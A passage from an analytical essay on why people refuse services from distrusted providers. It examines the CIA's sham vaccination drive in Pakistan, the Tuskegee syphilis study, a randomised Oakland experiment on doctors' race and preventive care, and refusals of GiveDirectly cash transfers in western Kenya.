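Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tried to measure how this affected vaccination. They used two rounds of a large government household survey, from 2010–11 and 2012–13, with data on 18,795 children under two. The survey covered 115 districts, home to 97 per cent of Pakistan's population, but not the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban was strongest. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on the child's vaccination card.

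Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann first sorted the children by date of birth. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, and the share with a dose hardly rises after that. Parents of children born before March 2011 had therefore mostly decided before the news broke, while parents of children born from July 2011 onwards decided after it. The main comparison leaves out children born in between. Measles vaccination starts at nine months, so for measles they left out a full year of births.

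They then ranked districts by the 2008 vote share of the Muttahida Majlis-e-Amal (MMA), a coalition of Islamist parties. The MMA did not officially support the Taliban, but many of its voters sympathised with the Taliban. Parents in districts where the MMA did better were probably more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's messages.

The method is called difference-in-differences, and in its simplest form the estimate is

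effect = (after − before, in high-support districts) − (after − before, in low-support districts).

If vaccination fell from 40 to 34 per cent in the first group and stayed at 45 in the second, for example, the effect would be −6 points. It would not matter that the two groups started at different levels. The actual model uses each district's exact vote share instead of two groups:

vaccinated = β (born after disclosure × Islamist support) + district + month of birth + age + controls.

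Support is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely districts differ. One standard deviation was about 11 percentage points of the vote. The table gives the results for first doses.

| Vaccine | Share with a dose on the card (%) | Fall per standard deviation (points) | Fall as % of that share | Boys (points) | Girls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0 | 5.8 | 14 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
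| Diphtheria, whooping cough, tetanus | 45.3 | 5.4 | 12 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Measles | 27.8 | 5.4 | 19 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 24.9 | 5.7 | 23 | 4.4 | 7.3 |

The working paper's headline figure, a fall of 12 to 20 per cent, is the range across the three vaccines for one standard deviation more Islamist support. The abstract of the journal version, *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), gives 23 to 39 per cent. This figure is larger because it compares a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support with one at the 10th, a gap of about two standard deviations. The working paper also reports this comparison. A brief by the two economists for the Cato Institute gives 9 to 13 per cent per standard deviation, which may come from an earlier version of the estimates.

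These figures do not measure the fall in vaccination for Pakistan as a whole, because the calculation excludes any change that affected every district equally. But in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age were about the same before and after the disclosure, so there is no sign that the method missed a large national fall.

Vaccination fell more among girls than boys, although the difference is statistically significant only for polio and the combined diphtheria vaccine. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann link the larger fall among girls to the rumour that the polio vaccine sterilised Muslim girls in particular. Another possible explanation is that parents who had become less keen on vaccination in general made less effort for daughters than for sons. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found a fall in hepatitis B vaccination in a second, smaller survey.

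### Whether the comparison is fair

The method works only if vaccination in high-support and low-support districts would have changed in the same way without the disclosure. Nobody can observe that directly, but the years before the disclosure give some indication. Among children born too early for the news to affect their vaccination, the gap between the two kinds of district fluctuated with no trend. The result also held after controlling for mothers' schooling, access to health care, local economic activity and armed conflict, although controlling for schooling reduced the polio estimate from 5.8 to 4.4 points.

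These checks can't rule out another cause that affected the same districts in 2011. The obvious candidate is the raid that killed bin Laden, which came two months before the Guardian's report and also fell between the births of the two groups of children. People who voted for Islamist parties might have turned against anything that looked American because American troops had killed him on Pakistani soil, even if they had never heard of Afridi. Pakistan had also made public health a provincial responsibility in 2010, and the main checks do not account for changes specific to one province.

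The reliance on vaccination cards is also a problem. Only 3.6 per cent of parents said their child had had no polio vaccine. About 55 per cent said their child had had it but had no card to prove it, and the study counts all of these children as unvaccinated. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann require a card because parents often overstate vaccination, and they found no significant difference between districts in how the share of families with a card changed. But most children in Pakistan get their vaccines in door-to-door drives, and the study did not count doses that parents reported from polio campaigns. The share of parents who said they had not vaccinated their child fell after the disclosure in both kinds of district. So the study is good evidence that recorded vaccination fell, but it does not show that nearly six more parents in every hundred turned vaccinators away.

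Official records do not suggest that vaccination fell because vaccinators stopped coming, since the number and size of polio drives changed no differently in high-support districts than in others. The killings of vaccinators, described below, began in July 2012, too late to explain much of the fall in first polio doses. The timing is less clear for measles, because children born after about October 2011 reached nine months, the age for the measles vaccine, after the killings had started.

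### The disclosure and the propaganda

The study can't fully separate the effect of the news about the operation from the effect of the Taliban's use of it, because both reached the same places in the same year. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann looked for clues in a 2013 survey about where people got their news. Vaccination fell most where people relied on clerics, relatives and local gatherings instead of mainstream news. Pakistani newspapers and television had covered the operation widely, so if the facts alone had put parents off, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed those outlets.

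This is only weak evidence that the propaganda was responsible. Mainstream outlets generally defended vaccines, so their audience heard the rebuttal along with the news, and relatives can pass on true stories as well as false ones. The pattern is the reverse of Nigeria's, where the Pfizer story had a clear effect only on mothers with some schooling. Pakistan had an organised movement that could spread the story to people who never read a newspaper.

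The *Supplement to “In Vaccines We Trust?”* (2021) contains a small model of how parents might have reasoned. Parents start with some odds that vaccines are safe and health workers trustworthy, and they vaccinate if the odds stay above even. The bad news multiplies the odds by (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is how reliable such news usually is. The Taliban's message then multiplies them by

(1 − qt)/(1 − q(1 − t)),

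where q is the probability, in the parent's eyes, that the Taliban reports honestly, and t is how often an honest Taliban would be right.

Suppose a mother is 80 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. If δ is 0.6, the news lowers her odds to about 2.7. If t is 0.8 and she puts the Taliban's honesty at 0.5, its message lowers them further, to about 1.8, and she still vaccinates. If she puts its honesty at 0.9, the message lowers them to about 0.9 instead, and she refuses.

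The model holds q fixed when the news breaks, but the news confirmed something the Taliban had been saying, which is an obvious reason to raise q. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann make this point when they write that the operation lent the Taliban credibility. If the disclosure raised the mother's q from 0.5 to 0.9, neither the disclosure nor the propaganda would have made her refuse without the other, so it would make little sense to ask what share of the fall in vaccination each one caused.

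### Why honest vaccinators lost trust

Pfizer ran its trial in Kano under its own name, so parents knew which company to blame. The CIA used what looked like an ordinary vaccination team, so parents who wanted to avoid the CIA could not tell which teams to avoid. Reassurance from the vaccinators was not much help, because even Afridi's own staff could have sincerely sworn that they were only there to vaccinate children.

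This makes some distrust of honest vaccinators reasonable, but how much depends on the family. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann searched the CIA's released records and the web and found no other case of the agency using health work as cover in Pakistan, while about 110,000 women worked in the country's community health programme in 2014. The chance that any one vaccinator was a spy was tiny. A spy's vaccine could also still protect the child. The threshold rule from the first section assumed that a deceptive offer brings no benefit, but if the vaccine works either way, accepting makes sense whenever

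B > (1 − p)H,

where p is now the probability that the team has no hidden purpose. For a family with nothing to interest an intelligence agency, the harm H was close to zero and refusing was a mistake. A family living near a militant commander might reasonably have feared that a visit would lead to a raid. Sterilisation would be a very large harm for any family, but the operation was not evidence of it.

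Parents may not have distinguished between these fears. In districts with more Islamist support, families also became less likely to take a sick child to a doctor, hospital or official health worker, by 6 percentage points for each standard deviation of support. Use of traditional birth attendants rose by nearly 4 points. Both changes suggest a wider loss of trust in official medicine, since neither has much to do with spying by vaccinators.

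Aid organisations suffered as well. In February 2012 InterAction, an alliance of nearly 200 American aid groups, protested in a letter to the CIA's director that the operation "casts doubt on the intentions and integrity of all humanitarian actors in Pakistan" (InterAction 2012, quoted by the Charity & Security Network).

Save the Children suffered most. Afridi told the Pakistani commission that the charity's country director had helped the CIA recruit him. The charity denied this, and Devpolicy's *The needle and the damage done* (2013) found no evidence for it in the commission's report. The commission itself called Afridi an unreliable witness, but it repeated the accusation in its findings and recommended that the security services help vet foreign charities. Pakistan gave the charity's six foreign staff four weeks to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan government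 expels Save the Children staff for alleged ties to CIA*. RFE/RL's *Pakistan halts ordered closure of Save the Children office* (2015) reports that police sealed the charity's Islamabad offices in June 2015, but that the government suspended the closure order within days. In this case a government refused the help, and it may have had other reasons to want a foreign charity out.

### The killings and the CIA's promise

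A campaign of violence against vaccination workers began in Karachi in July 2012, and attackers struck in several districts during a national drive that December. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann report that seventy health workers were killed. In April 2013 the Taliban promised to leave polio drives alone if nobody used them for spying and the vaccine met Islamic rules, but the attacks continued.

The operation gave the killers a justification, but it is less clear that it caused the killings. The CIA (2014) pointed out in an email to a reporter that militants in Pakistan had been attacking aid workers for years before the raid. However, the agency had an obvious interest in saying so, and it was referring to aid workers in general. The campaign against vaccinators came a year after the disclosure and a month after the edict that named Afridi.

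The deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama in January 2013 to object to the use of vaccination as cover. The White House replied in May 2014 that, since August 2013, CIA policy had barred the operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers anywhere in the world. The policy also barred the agency from seeking or exploiting genetic material obtained through such programmes. The CIA told a reporter that it hoped to "dispel one canard" that militants used to justify attacks.

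The CIA's promise not to use vaccination programmes in its operations was the right policy but a weak way to win back trust. It was secret for its first nine months, so it could not reassure anyone during that time. Outsiders cannot check whether the agency is keeping it, and the people asked to believe it are those the agency deceived. It also covers only vaccination, so a spy might still pose as a nutrition worker. It did not bind the rest of the American government either. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had used hundreds of fake social media accounts during the COVID-19 pandemic to turn people in the Philippines, Central Asia and the Middle East against a Chinese vaccine. That did not break the CIA's promise, but a sceptical parent in Pakistan has little reason to care which American agency was responsible.

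### Polio and refusal since then

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that, after the disclosure, each standard deviation of additional Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district each year, nearly double the average of about 0.9. But their later figures come from 2011 and 2014, and by 2014 the Taliban had banned vaccination in parts of the tribal areas. Some of the extra cases in nearby districts could have come from there.

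Vaccination seems to have fallen less among children born after mid-2012. Around that time vaccinators started working with religious leaders and carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines, which may have helped. In 2021 Pakistan recorded a single case of wild polio. People still remembered Afridi then, so memory of the operation was evidently not enough to keep the virus spreading widely.

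Cases rose again to 74 in 2024, then fell to 31 in 2025, a figure given in Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). The count for 2026 was 12 by 4 December. Indian news reports such as Webindia123's *Pakistan's polio crisis deepens as vaccine refusals and public distrust persist* (2026) still blame refusal, and in October Pakistani officials asked religious leaders and the media to help counter misinformation. But case counts don't measure how many parents refuse, or how many of those who do are thinking of the CIA. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) places four of the 12 cases in Bannu, a north-western district where officials say security problems have kept vaccinators from reaching children.

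Vaccinators still work under police guard in parts of Pakistan. In February 2026, an officer guarding a team in Balochistan was killed, according to a news story reposted in the FluTrackers forum thread *Pakistan* (2026). An armed escort may make a team harder to trust for parents who already suspect that vaccinators work for someone else.

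## Tuskegee, and the same check-up offered by different doctors in Oakland

The US Public Health Service deceived its own patients in Macon County, Alabama, for forty years, whereas the deception in Pakistan came from an intelligence agency using a vaccination drive as cover. Starting in 1932, the Service followed about 600 Black men to see what untreated syphilis does. Of these men, 399 had the disease, according to Claudio (2007) in *Environmental Justice*. Syphilis begins with an ulcer and a rash, but years later it can destroy bone, damage the main artery from the heart, and cause blindness and dementia.

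According to *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016), the agency offered the men physical examinations, hot meals and money for burial. Most of the men believed they were getting treatment. The story reached the press in 1972, and the study ended that year. By then few of the men were alive, and dozens of their wives and children had caught the disease.

The usual account leaves out the three Black-run institutions, the Tuskegee Institute and two local hospitals, that coordinated the work on the ground. *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) points out their role and notes that some of the men did receive treatment, including penicillin. Treating some of the men does not excuse deceiving the rest. The Black institutions' involvement shows that sharing a patient's race does not make a provider safe.

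### Estimating the effect on older Black men

Before 1972, Black Americans were catching up with white Americans in health care use. Between 1963–64 and 1967–68, the share of Black men aged 45 to 74 who had contact with a medical professional in the past year rose from 54 to 64 per cent, twice the gain among white men. Death rates were converging too. In the early 1970s the gap began to widen again between older Black and white men, but not between Black and white women.

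Alsan and Wanamaker tested whether news of the study was responsible. They used a national health survey for doctor and hospital visits, and county death records from 1968 to 1988. Their method adds a third comparison to the difference-in-differences used in Pakistan. In its simplest form,

effect = (change for Black men − change for white men, near Tuskegee) − (change for Black men − change for white men, far from Tuskegee).

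Suppose that near Tuskegee the share of Black men seeing a doctor fell by 8 percentage points relative to white men, and in distant states it fell by 2. The estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points. A change that affected Black men equally across the country would cancel out, and so would one that affected Black and white men in Alabama equally. Alsan and Wanamaker also used Black women as a comparison group, and the local number of Black migrants from Alabama as another measure of closeness.

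They found that after the disclosure, older Black men nearer to Tuskegee saw doctors less, went to hospital less, distrusted medicine more and died sooner. They estimate that Black men's life expectancy at 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, about 35 per cent of the 1980 gap between Black and white men. The true fall in doctor visits could be larger than the survey shows, because the Public Health Service sponsored the survey and the most distrustful men may have refused to answer it.

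*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a reassessment in Econ Journal Watch, re-examines the data and concludes that the original analysis rested on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that there is no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised Black men's mortality.

One disputed assumption is that news of the Tuskegee study changed Black women's beliefs less than Black men's. Alsan and Wanamaker argue that most Black women had already met trustworthy doctors during childbirth. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* replies that a woman can have a baby in hospital and still distrust doctors enough to avoid screening later, and that Black men and women presumably talked to each other about their fears.

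Geography is a bigger problem. The same post notes that a circle around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's health could have worsened for many other reasons. *Political Power and Mortality* (2025) points to one possible reason. It reports that deaths among non-white men over 50 rose by about 3 per cent in areas covered by the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and finds that exposure to news of Tuskegee is unlikely to explain the rise. The statistical evidence for the rise is only suggestive, and deaths rose similarly among white men of the same age, so the comparison with white men would remove at least part of it.

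Alsan and Wanamaker's result is therefore weaker evidence than its precise figures make it seem. The news plausibly kept some men away from doctors, but the size of the effect is unsettled. The effect on deaths is harder to establish than the effect on visits because many other things influence mortality.

A Black patient in 1972 had good reason to doubt the Public Health Service and some reason to doubt doctors in general, because federal, state and county health officials and local hospitals had all taken part in the Tuskegee study. But avoiding every doctor was a poor defence against this abuse, because the harm came from going untreated. Looking for a different doctor would have made more sense, provided the patient could tell which ones to trust. The survey and death records can't show whether men who stayed away would have accepted care from someone else.

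### The clinic in Oakland

An experiment in California tested that question directly by offering Black men the same check-up from different doctors. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited 1,374 men at 19 Black barbershops and two flea markets in and around Oakland in the autumn and winter of 2017–18. Each man filled in a questionnaire, partly about trust in doctors, and received a coupon for a free health screening. The researchers set up their own clinic, which opened on 11 Saturdays, and they paid men $50 to come and offered them free rides.

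About half the men came to the clinic. They were poorer and less healthy than those who stayed away, and less likely to have a regular doctor. Software on a tablet randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six Black and eight white or Asian American. The doctors knew the project aimed to increase preventive care among Black men, but the researchers did not tell them it was about the doctor's race.

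Each man then made his choices twice. First, alone in a room, he saw a photograph of his doctor on the tablet, with a short description that was the same for every doctor. He could choose any of four checks: blood pressure, body mass index (a measure of weight relative to height), diabetes and cholesterol. The last two needed a finger-prick of blood. He could also choose a flu vaccination, with a randomly chosen payment of nothing, $5 or $10 for selecting it. He had already received his $50 and would keep it even if he declined everything.

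Then he met the doctor, who encouraged him to have every service, and he could change his mind. In all, 637 men completed the study, 313 with a Black doctor and 324 with a non-Black one.

### Choices before and after meeting the doctor

When men had seen only a photograph of their doctor, there was no detectable difference between the number of services they chose from Black and non-Black doctors. After they met the doctor, their choices differed clearly by the doctor's race. The table shows the percentage of men with a non-Black doctor who chose each service, and how many percentage points higher or lower it was for men with a Black doctor.

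| Service | Before: non-Black doctor (%) | Before: difference with Black doctor | After: non-Black doctor (%) | After: difference with Black doctor | p-value, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56 | +3 | 72 | +11 | 0.25 |
| Body mass index | 50 | +2 | 60 | +16 | 0.22 |
| Diabetes | 37 | +5 | 42 | +20 | 0.04 |
| Cholesterol | 35 | +1 | 36 | +26 | 0.02 |
| Flu vaccination | 20 | −1 | 18 | +10 | 0.05 |

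The flu vaccination percentages are for men offered no payment. The p-values come from a test suited to a small number of doctors. Alsan and colleagues recalculated the gap for each of the 3,003 ways to pick six doctors out of 14, as if those six were the Black doctors. The p-value is the share of groups that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. For cholesterol, that was about 2 per cent.

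Non-Black doctors persuaded some men to have the two checks that involved no needle. Acceptance of the blood pressure check, for example, rose from 56 to 72 per cent after men met a non-Black doctor. But non-Black doctors had almost no success with the three services that involved a needle, which the paper calls invasive, while Black doctors raised acceptance of all three. Black doctors also persuaded more men to have the non-invasive checks, but those differences could be due to chance.

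Offering men money also raised the share who chose the flu vaccination on the tablet, by 19 percentage points for $5 and 30 for $10. Some of these men later declined the injection, often citing a medical reason, and more did so with non-Black doctors (26 per cent) than with Black doctors (18 per cent). In the end, a payment of either size raised vaccination by about 22 percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a Black doctor. Still, Black doctors persuaded about a quarter of the men who had turned down both the payment and the vaccination.

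### Better motives or better conversation

Alsan and colleagues conclude that better communication explains the result and that simple aversion to non-Black doctors was not important. A Black patient might take a doctor's race as a sign of good intentions, but if that were the whole explanation, seeing the doctor's race in the photograph should have changed his choices.

The photograph is an imperfect test because choices on the tablet were not binding, so a wary man could tick a box and wait to see what the doctor was like. The estimates are also too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. For the four checks taken together, the data are compatible with selection rates from about 5 percentage points lower to 11 points higher for Black doctors.

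The direct evidence for better communication is thin. Men with Black doctors were 10 points more likely to raise matters unrelated to the screening, but the margin of error easily includes zero. The link between having a Black doctor and talking more was stronger among men who had an invasive service. This is hard to interpret, because good conversation may have persuaded them to accept the service, or they may have talked more because accepting it kept them there longer, by about 12 minutes on average. Alsan and colleagues found that the pattern held after adjusting for the length of the visit, but that does not show whether the talking or the acceptance came first.

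Some results suggest that trust in motives mattered too. Fifty men had said on the questionnaire that they would "not at all" trust doctors to make decisions for them. Having a Black doctor raised acceptance of invasive services by 14 points more among these men than among men who trusted doctors completely. One man refused the flu vaccination for "fear of being experimented on". Alsan and colleagues take this as a possible reference to Tuskegee, but acknowledge that he was taking part in an experiment.

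Trust in a doctor's competence seems to have mattered less. In a separate survey of 1,490 Black and white men, respondents chose a doctor of their own race only about half the time when asked who would be best qualified. When asked who would best understand their concerns, about 65 per cent of Black men and 70 per cent of white men chose a doctor of their own race. Both groups showed this preference, which counts against explaining it by Tuskegee alone.

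Communication and trust in a doctor's motives are hard to separate because each can produce the other. A man may speak openly because he already trusts the doctor, or come to trust him because the conversation goes well. Giving every doctor the same script would have helped to separate the two, but Alsan and colleagues decided against it because a script could have made the doctors seem less genuine. They can still conclude that most of the effect depended on the men meeting the doctor.

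### Whether fourteen doctors are enough

The experiment assigned men to doctors at random, but this doesn't rule out differences other than race between the Black doctors and the rest. If the six Black doctors happened to be unusually persuasive, that would have produced the same gap. City Journal's *disastrous push to resegregate health care*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this objection and adds that the study had no proper comparison group of non-Black patients. Such a group would have shown whether the Black doctors persuaded everyone or mainly Black men.

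Alsan and colleagues had only 12 such patients, and these men were 20 percentage points less likely to accept invasive services from Black doctors. One would expect the opposite if the Black doctors were simply better at persuading people, but 12 men recruited by accident cannot settle the question.

Other, more useful checks show that no single doctor explains the result. The gap is still 12 points without the most successful Black doctor, and about 11 if the least successful non-Black doctor is left out as well. The Black and non-Black doctors had similar experience and scored about the same on medical questions, and the non-Black doctors were more likely to describe themselves as persuasive. Patients rated both groups at about 4.8 out of 5.

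The 3,003 regroupings make it unlikely that the gap came from chance differences between individual doctors, but they can't rule out some other quality that the Black doctors shared. For example, more of the Black doctors than the others regularly treated Black men. This experience did not predict a doctor's results, but a comparison of 14 doctors could easily miss such a relationship. Repeating the study with many more doctors and with patients of several races would be the best answer to City Journal.

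Evidence from ordinary medical care is mixed. Alsan and colleagues cite two 2018 studies in which hospital patients were less likely to die when their doctor shared their race or sex, but also a review of 30 observational studies that reached no firm conclusion. City Journal cites a 2011 study of 22,000 patients that found no meaningful improvement in health. These studies measure different things from the Oakland experiment, and in ordinary care patients often choose their doctors, which makes fair comparison difficult.

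### From a finger-prick to deaths from heart disease

Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could close 19 per cent of the gap in deaths from heart and circulatory disease between Black and white men. They combined the extra screening seen in Oakland with published simulations of how screening affects health, and estimated 622 fewer deaths per 100,000 Black men over about 40 years, or 15.6 a year. Annual death rates were 350.3 per 100,000 for Black men and 268.4 for white men, so 15.6 fewer deaths would close about 19 per cent of the 81.9 gap.

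This estimate assumes that everyone whose test finds a problem gets the recommended treatment and follows it. Alsan and colleagues call it an upper bound, but add that the real benefit could be larger if patients also follow a Black doctor's advice more closely. About 30 per cent of the men screened had high blood pressure and 15 per cent had blood sugar in the diabetic range, so City Journal's objection that screening helps only people at real risk is weak here.

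A more serious problem is that declining a test in this clinic did not always mean going without it. Non-Black doctors often recorded that a man said he would get the service from his regular doctor. Some of these men were probably making a polite excuse, but others may have meant it, and any who did get the service elsewhere lost little by refusing. The estimate also extends the effect of one Saturday's meeting over decades.

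The gap in life expectancy between Black and white men has grown from the 4.5 years that Alsan and colleagues used. *Exploring Health Priorities in the Barbershop*, published in 2026, puts it at 6.4 years, with Black men living to 67.6 and white men to 74.0. The 19 per cent is best read as illustrating what persuasion could achieve if good treatment followed.

There are also few Black doctors to provide the care. Black men make up about 12 per cent of American men but 3 per cent of male doctors, and fewer entered medical school in 2014 (515) than in 1978 (542). Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman (2020) nevertheless suggest in *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* that a more diverse medical workforce may be the most promising way to improve minority patients' trust.

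### What random assignment can and cannot establish

The Oakland experiment is much stronger evidence about the effect of the provider than any of the historical cases. When Kano accepted vaccine from Indonesia, the apparent source, the people vouching for it and the political pressure had all changed. In Oakland, the clinic, services and price were the same for both groups, and men were randomly assigned to doctors. The result therefore doesn't depend on estimating how vaccination or mortality would have changed without a scandal.

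The result also gives a minimum for provider-based refusal. Let a be the share of men who would accept the cholesterol test only from one of the Black doctors, and b the share who would accept it only from one of the others. The experiment measures the difference,

a − b = 0.26,

and since b cannot be negative, a must be at least 0.26. So about a quarter of the men or more would have turned down the test from a non-Black doctor but accepted it from a Black one, though the margin of error runs from roughly 12 to 39 per cent. The experiment cannot identify which men these were. Nor can it show that all of them distrusted the doctor, since some may simply have heard a less convincing case for the test.

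The study also provides little evidence about people who refuse to deal with a provider at all. Every man in the results had agreed to a questionnaire, travelled to a clinic whose staff wore Stanford University's logo, and stayed to meet a doctor. There is no record of the men who turned the recruiters away at the barbershop. Among those who filled in the questionnaire, the men who came to the clinic were about as mistrustful of medicine as the men who did not, so distrust does not seem to explain who used the coupon. But all of them had been offered $50 and a free ride, and the study did not vary who ran the clinic.

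## Free cash refused by households in western Kenya

In 2015 and 2016, an American charity offered households in and around Homa Bay County, in western Kenya, about $1,000 each to spend as they liked. Nearly half of the households it approached refused to sign up. The Oakland results, by contrast, cover only men who had agreed to visit the clinic.

The charity, GiveDirectly, gives poor families money instead of goods or training. Its staff explain the programme at a village meeting, go from house to house to see who qualifies, and send the money in instalments through M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service. GiveDirectly calls the sum roughly a year's salary. J-PAL's *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Civic Engagement in Kenya* puts it at about 75 per cent of recipient households' yearly spending. *Aspiring to a Better Future* (Orkin, Garlick and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 60 per cent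 of yearly consumption, including food families grew themselves.

Orkin and colleagues also provide good evidence that the money helped. They ran a randomised trial with GiveDirectly in 415 villages in Homa Bay and nearby Siaya County. After 17 months, poor households offered the cash scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on an index of earnings, consumption, assets and investment than households offered only a placebo workshop, roughly the gap between the 50th and 59th percentiles. According to *Just money, with no strings attached*, a press article reposted on e-mc2.gr, a 2025 study found that GiveDirectly's payments in rural Kenya cut infant deaths by 48 per cent.

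GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has compiled follow-up surveys of recipients, in which 2.6 per cent of answers from Kenya reported theft and 2.4 per cent reported domestic violence. The surveys had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this the money caused.

### The refusals and the charity's response

GiveDirectly had worked in Siaya since 2011, and over 95 per cent of the households it invited there had accepted. Business Insider's *A revolutionary experiment in giving 6,000 people free money* gives the usual refusal rate in East Africa as 4 to 6 per cent. The charity moved into Homa Bay in July 2015, and about 45 per cent of households in that county and neighbouring areas declined, according to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016).

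A 2017 report by Weber and Saltzman for the American broadcaster PBS features a farmer, Magline Awino Ndiwa, who had taken the money and built a bigger house. She said some of her neighbours had refused it because they thought they would have to give up their children, or would die. In the same report, a man in a crowd asks GiveDirectly's staff, "What is the religion behind this thing?"

According to GiveDirectly, people found it hard to believe that a new organisation would give away so much for nothing, so they made up stories about the money, including rumours of cults and devil worship. GiveWell's *A conversation with Ian Bassin and Piali Mukhopadhyay* (2016) records other hypotheses from GiveDirectly's managers. Religious or political leaders might be turning people against the payments, the approaching national elections might be making this worse, and the area might have had bad experiences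 with charities. Programmes for HIV, clean water, farming, education and women's empowerment had all met resistance there, so the problem was probably not peculiar to cash or to GiveDirectly.

The charity considered leaving, but it had a large research project under way in Homa Bay and worried that the rumours would spread. It set up an outreach team, went on the radio, asked respected local people for help and publicised the experiences of past recipients. Within two months, refusals fell from 80 to 20 per cent in parts of Nyando, a nearby sub-county, but stayed at around 40 per cent in Rachuonyo East. In August 2016 the managers told GiveWell that average refusals had dropped from 70 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent, but had "rebounded significantly" in the previous couple of weeks.

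These figures are weak evidence of whether the outreach worked. GiveDirectly planned to test different approaches against each other, but it reported the falls without comparison areas, and rumours can fade or return by themselves. GiveWell reports that in early 2017, 22 per cent of households in Kenya still refused to take part in GiveDirectly's census, compared with 0.3 per cent in Uganda and 0.06 per cent in Rwanda. GiveDirectly filed 68 per cent of the complaints it received in Kenya under "program is evil/from the devil". In 2026, it still listed Homa Bay among the main counties for its large cash grants.

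Disbelief alone doesn't explain the refusals, because people who only doubt that the money will come lose little by signing up. In *Helen and Kevin*, GiveDirectly's interviews with recipients, two women who had doubted the promise enrolled anyway and waited to see. One of them, Christine, began to believe it when staff brought her a phone. Doubting such promises can be reasonable. *Information gaps drive mistrust in cash transfer programs* (Langat 2019) describes families in north-eastern Kenya who registered for two other cash programmes and then stopped receiving payments without knowing why.

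Helen instead asked whether the money was a loan, because borrowing without her husband's knowledge and with no means of repaying would have been a disaster. Her husband, Kevin, had heard on the radio about devil worshippers who handed out money and later demanded a child, a wife or the recipient himself as a sacrifice. He told her to enquire thoroughly before accepting. They took the money once they were both satisfied that nothing would be demanded in return.

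### Gifts, debts and patrons

*The gift of free money* (Schmidt 2022) explains the refusals differently. Mario Schmidt, an anthropologist who had been visiting part of Homa Bay for ten years, draws on 15 long interviews with recipients, people who refused, people who did not qualify, and former field staff. He argues that people there understood money as something that ties them to others. They earned it, traded for it, received it from those close to them, or got it from a patron who expected interest or loyalty. GiveDirectly's money came from unnamed strangers who asked for nothing, so people tried to work out which of these kinds it really was.

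Many decided that they would later learn what they had to give in return for the cash. They called it "blood money" and said that the charity's motto was "You live well, but you live short". People told stories of women who laid eggs, a huge snake in Lake Victoria that vomited the cash, and Norwegians who abducted children for infertile couples. Some threw away their phones to cut the connection. The stories resemble an older belief about "bitter money", which an anthropologist had recorded nearby in the 1980s. Bitter money came from theft, windfalls or the sale of ancestral land, and people believed that spending it on a marriage payment could make the bride infertile.

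Others thought the money was the start of a long relationship with a donor. GiveDirectly had handed out a brochure of possible uses to show that recipients were free to choose how to spend the money. The people Schmidt interviewed remembered only respectable uses, such as houses, cattle and shops. They concluded that they should buy things an inspector could see, so that the donor would come back with more.

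This complicates the idea, raised in the first section, that people refuse gifts to avoid depending on the giver. In a shorter essay for The Elephant, Schmidt writes that most of those who refused believed the cash was part of a hidden trade, whereas people who hoped to depend on a patron for lasting support accepted. Those who refused feared a debt to an unknown creditor on unknown terms.

Schmidt's third explanation is political. A former GiveDirectly officer told him that an elected local politician had tried to become the charity's public face in the area and to divert its money to herself. When that failed, she spread rumours at funerals and church services. She was short of campaign funds, and free cash from outsiders would have made her own handouts to voters look small.

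GiveDirectly treated the refusals as a problem that better outreach could fix. Schmidt thinks this addresses the wrong problem, because people who are repeatedly told that the money is free still don't know who is giving it or why. The charity could not easily tell them. Introducing individual donors would create the personal obligations it wanted to avoid, and working through local politicians would expose it to accusations of corruption.

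Schmidt's account does not easily explain why the same unexplained cash caused no such trouble elsewhere. Nearly everyone accepted it in Siaya, where people are also mostly Luo, and in Uganda and Rwanda. Schmidt has a partial answer for Siaya. Barack Obama's father came from a village there, and a rumour spread that Obama and the Luo politician Raila Odinga had arranged the payments to make up for elections stolen from Odinga. Field staff told Schmidt that the rumour helped people accept the programme. It was false, but it gave the money a known sender with an understandable motive. This supports Schmidt's view that the missing explanation mattered, but it also makes his view closer to GiveDirectly's than he suggests, because a motive is a kind of information.

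Some people would probably have refused the money from anyone. One man told Schmidt that his father and his church had taught him never to take anything for free. He also turned down the 500 shillings, about $5, that Schmidt offered to thank him for the interview. Ndiwa's co-wife, Mary Akoth, told PBS that nobody could be comfortable taking money they had not worked for. Both objected to unearned money rather than to GiveDirectly, so only part of the 45 per cent counts as refusal because of the provider, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

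### How generosity can make people suspicious

A large gift can reasonably lower someone's trust in the giver. Suppose a woman believes that 95 per cent of strangers are honest. She thinks that an honest stranger would offer her a year's income with probability 0.01, because few people are that generous, and that a dishonest one would do so with probability 0.10, because it makes good bait. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, which says how to update a belief on new evidence, her confidence after the offer should be

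(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.0095 / 0.0145 ≈ 0.66.

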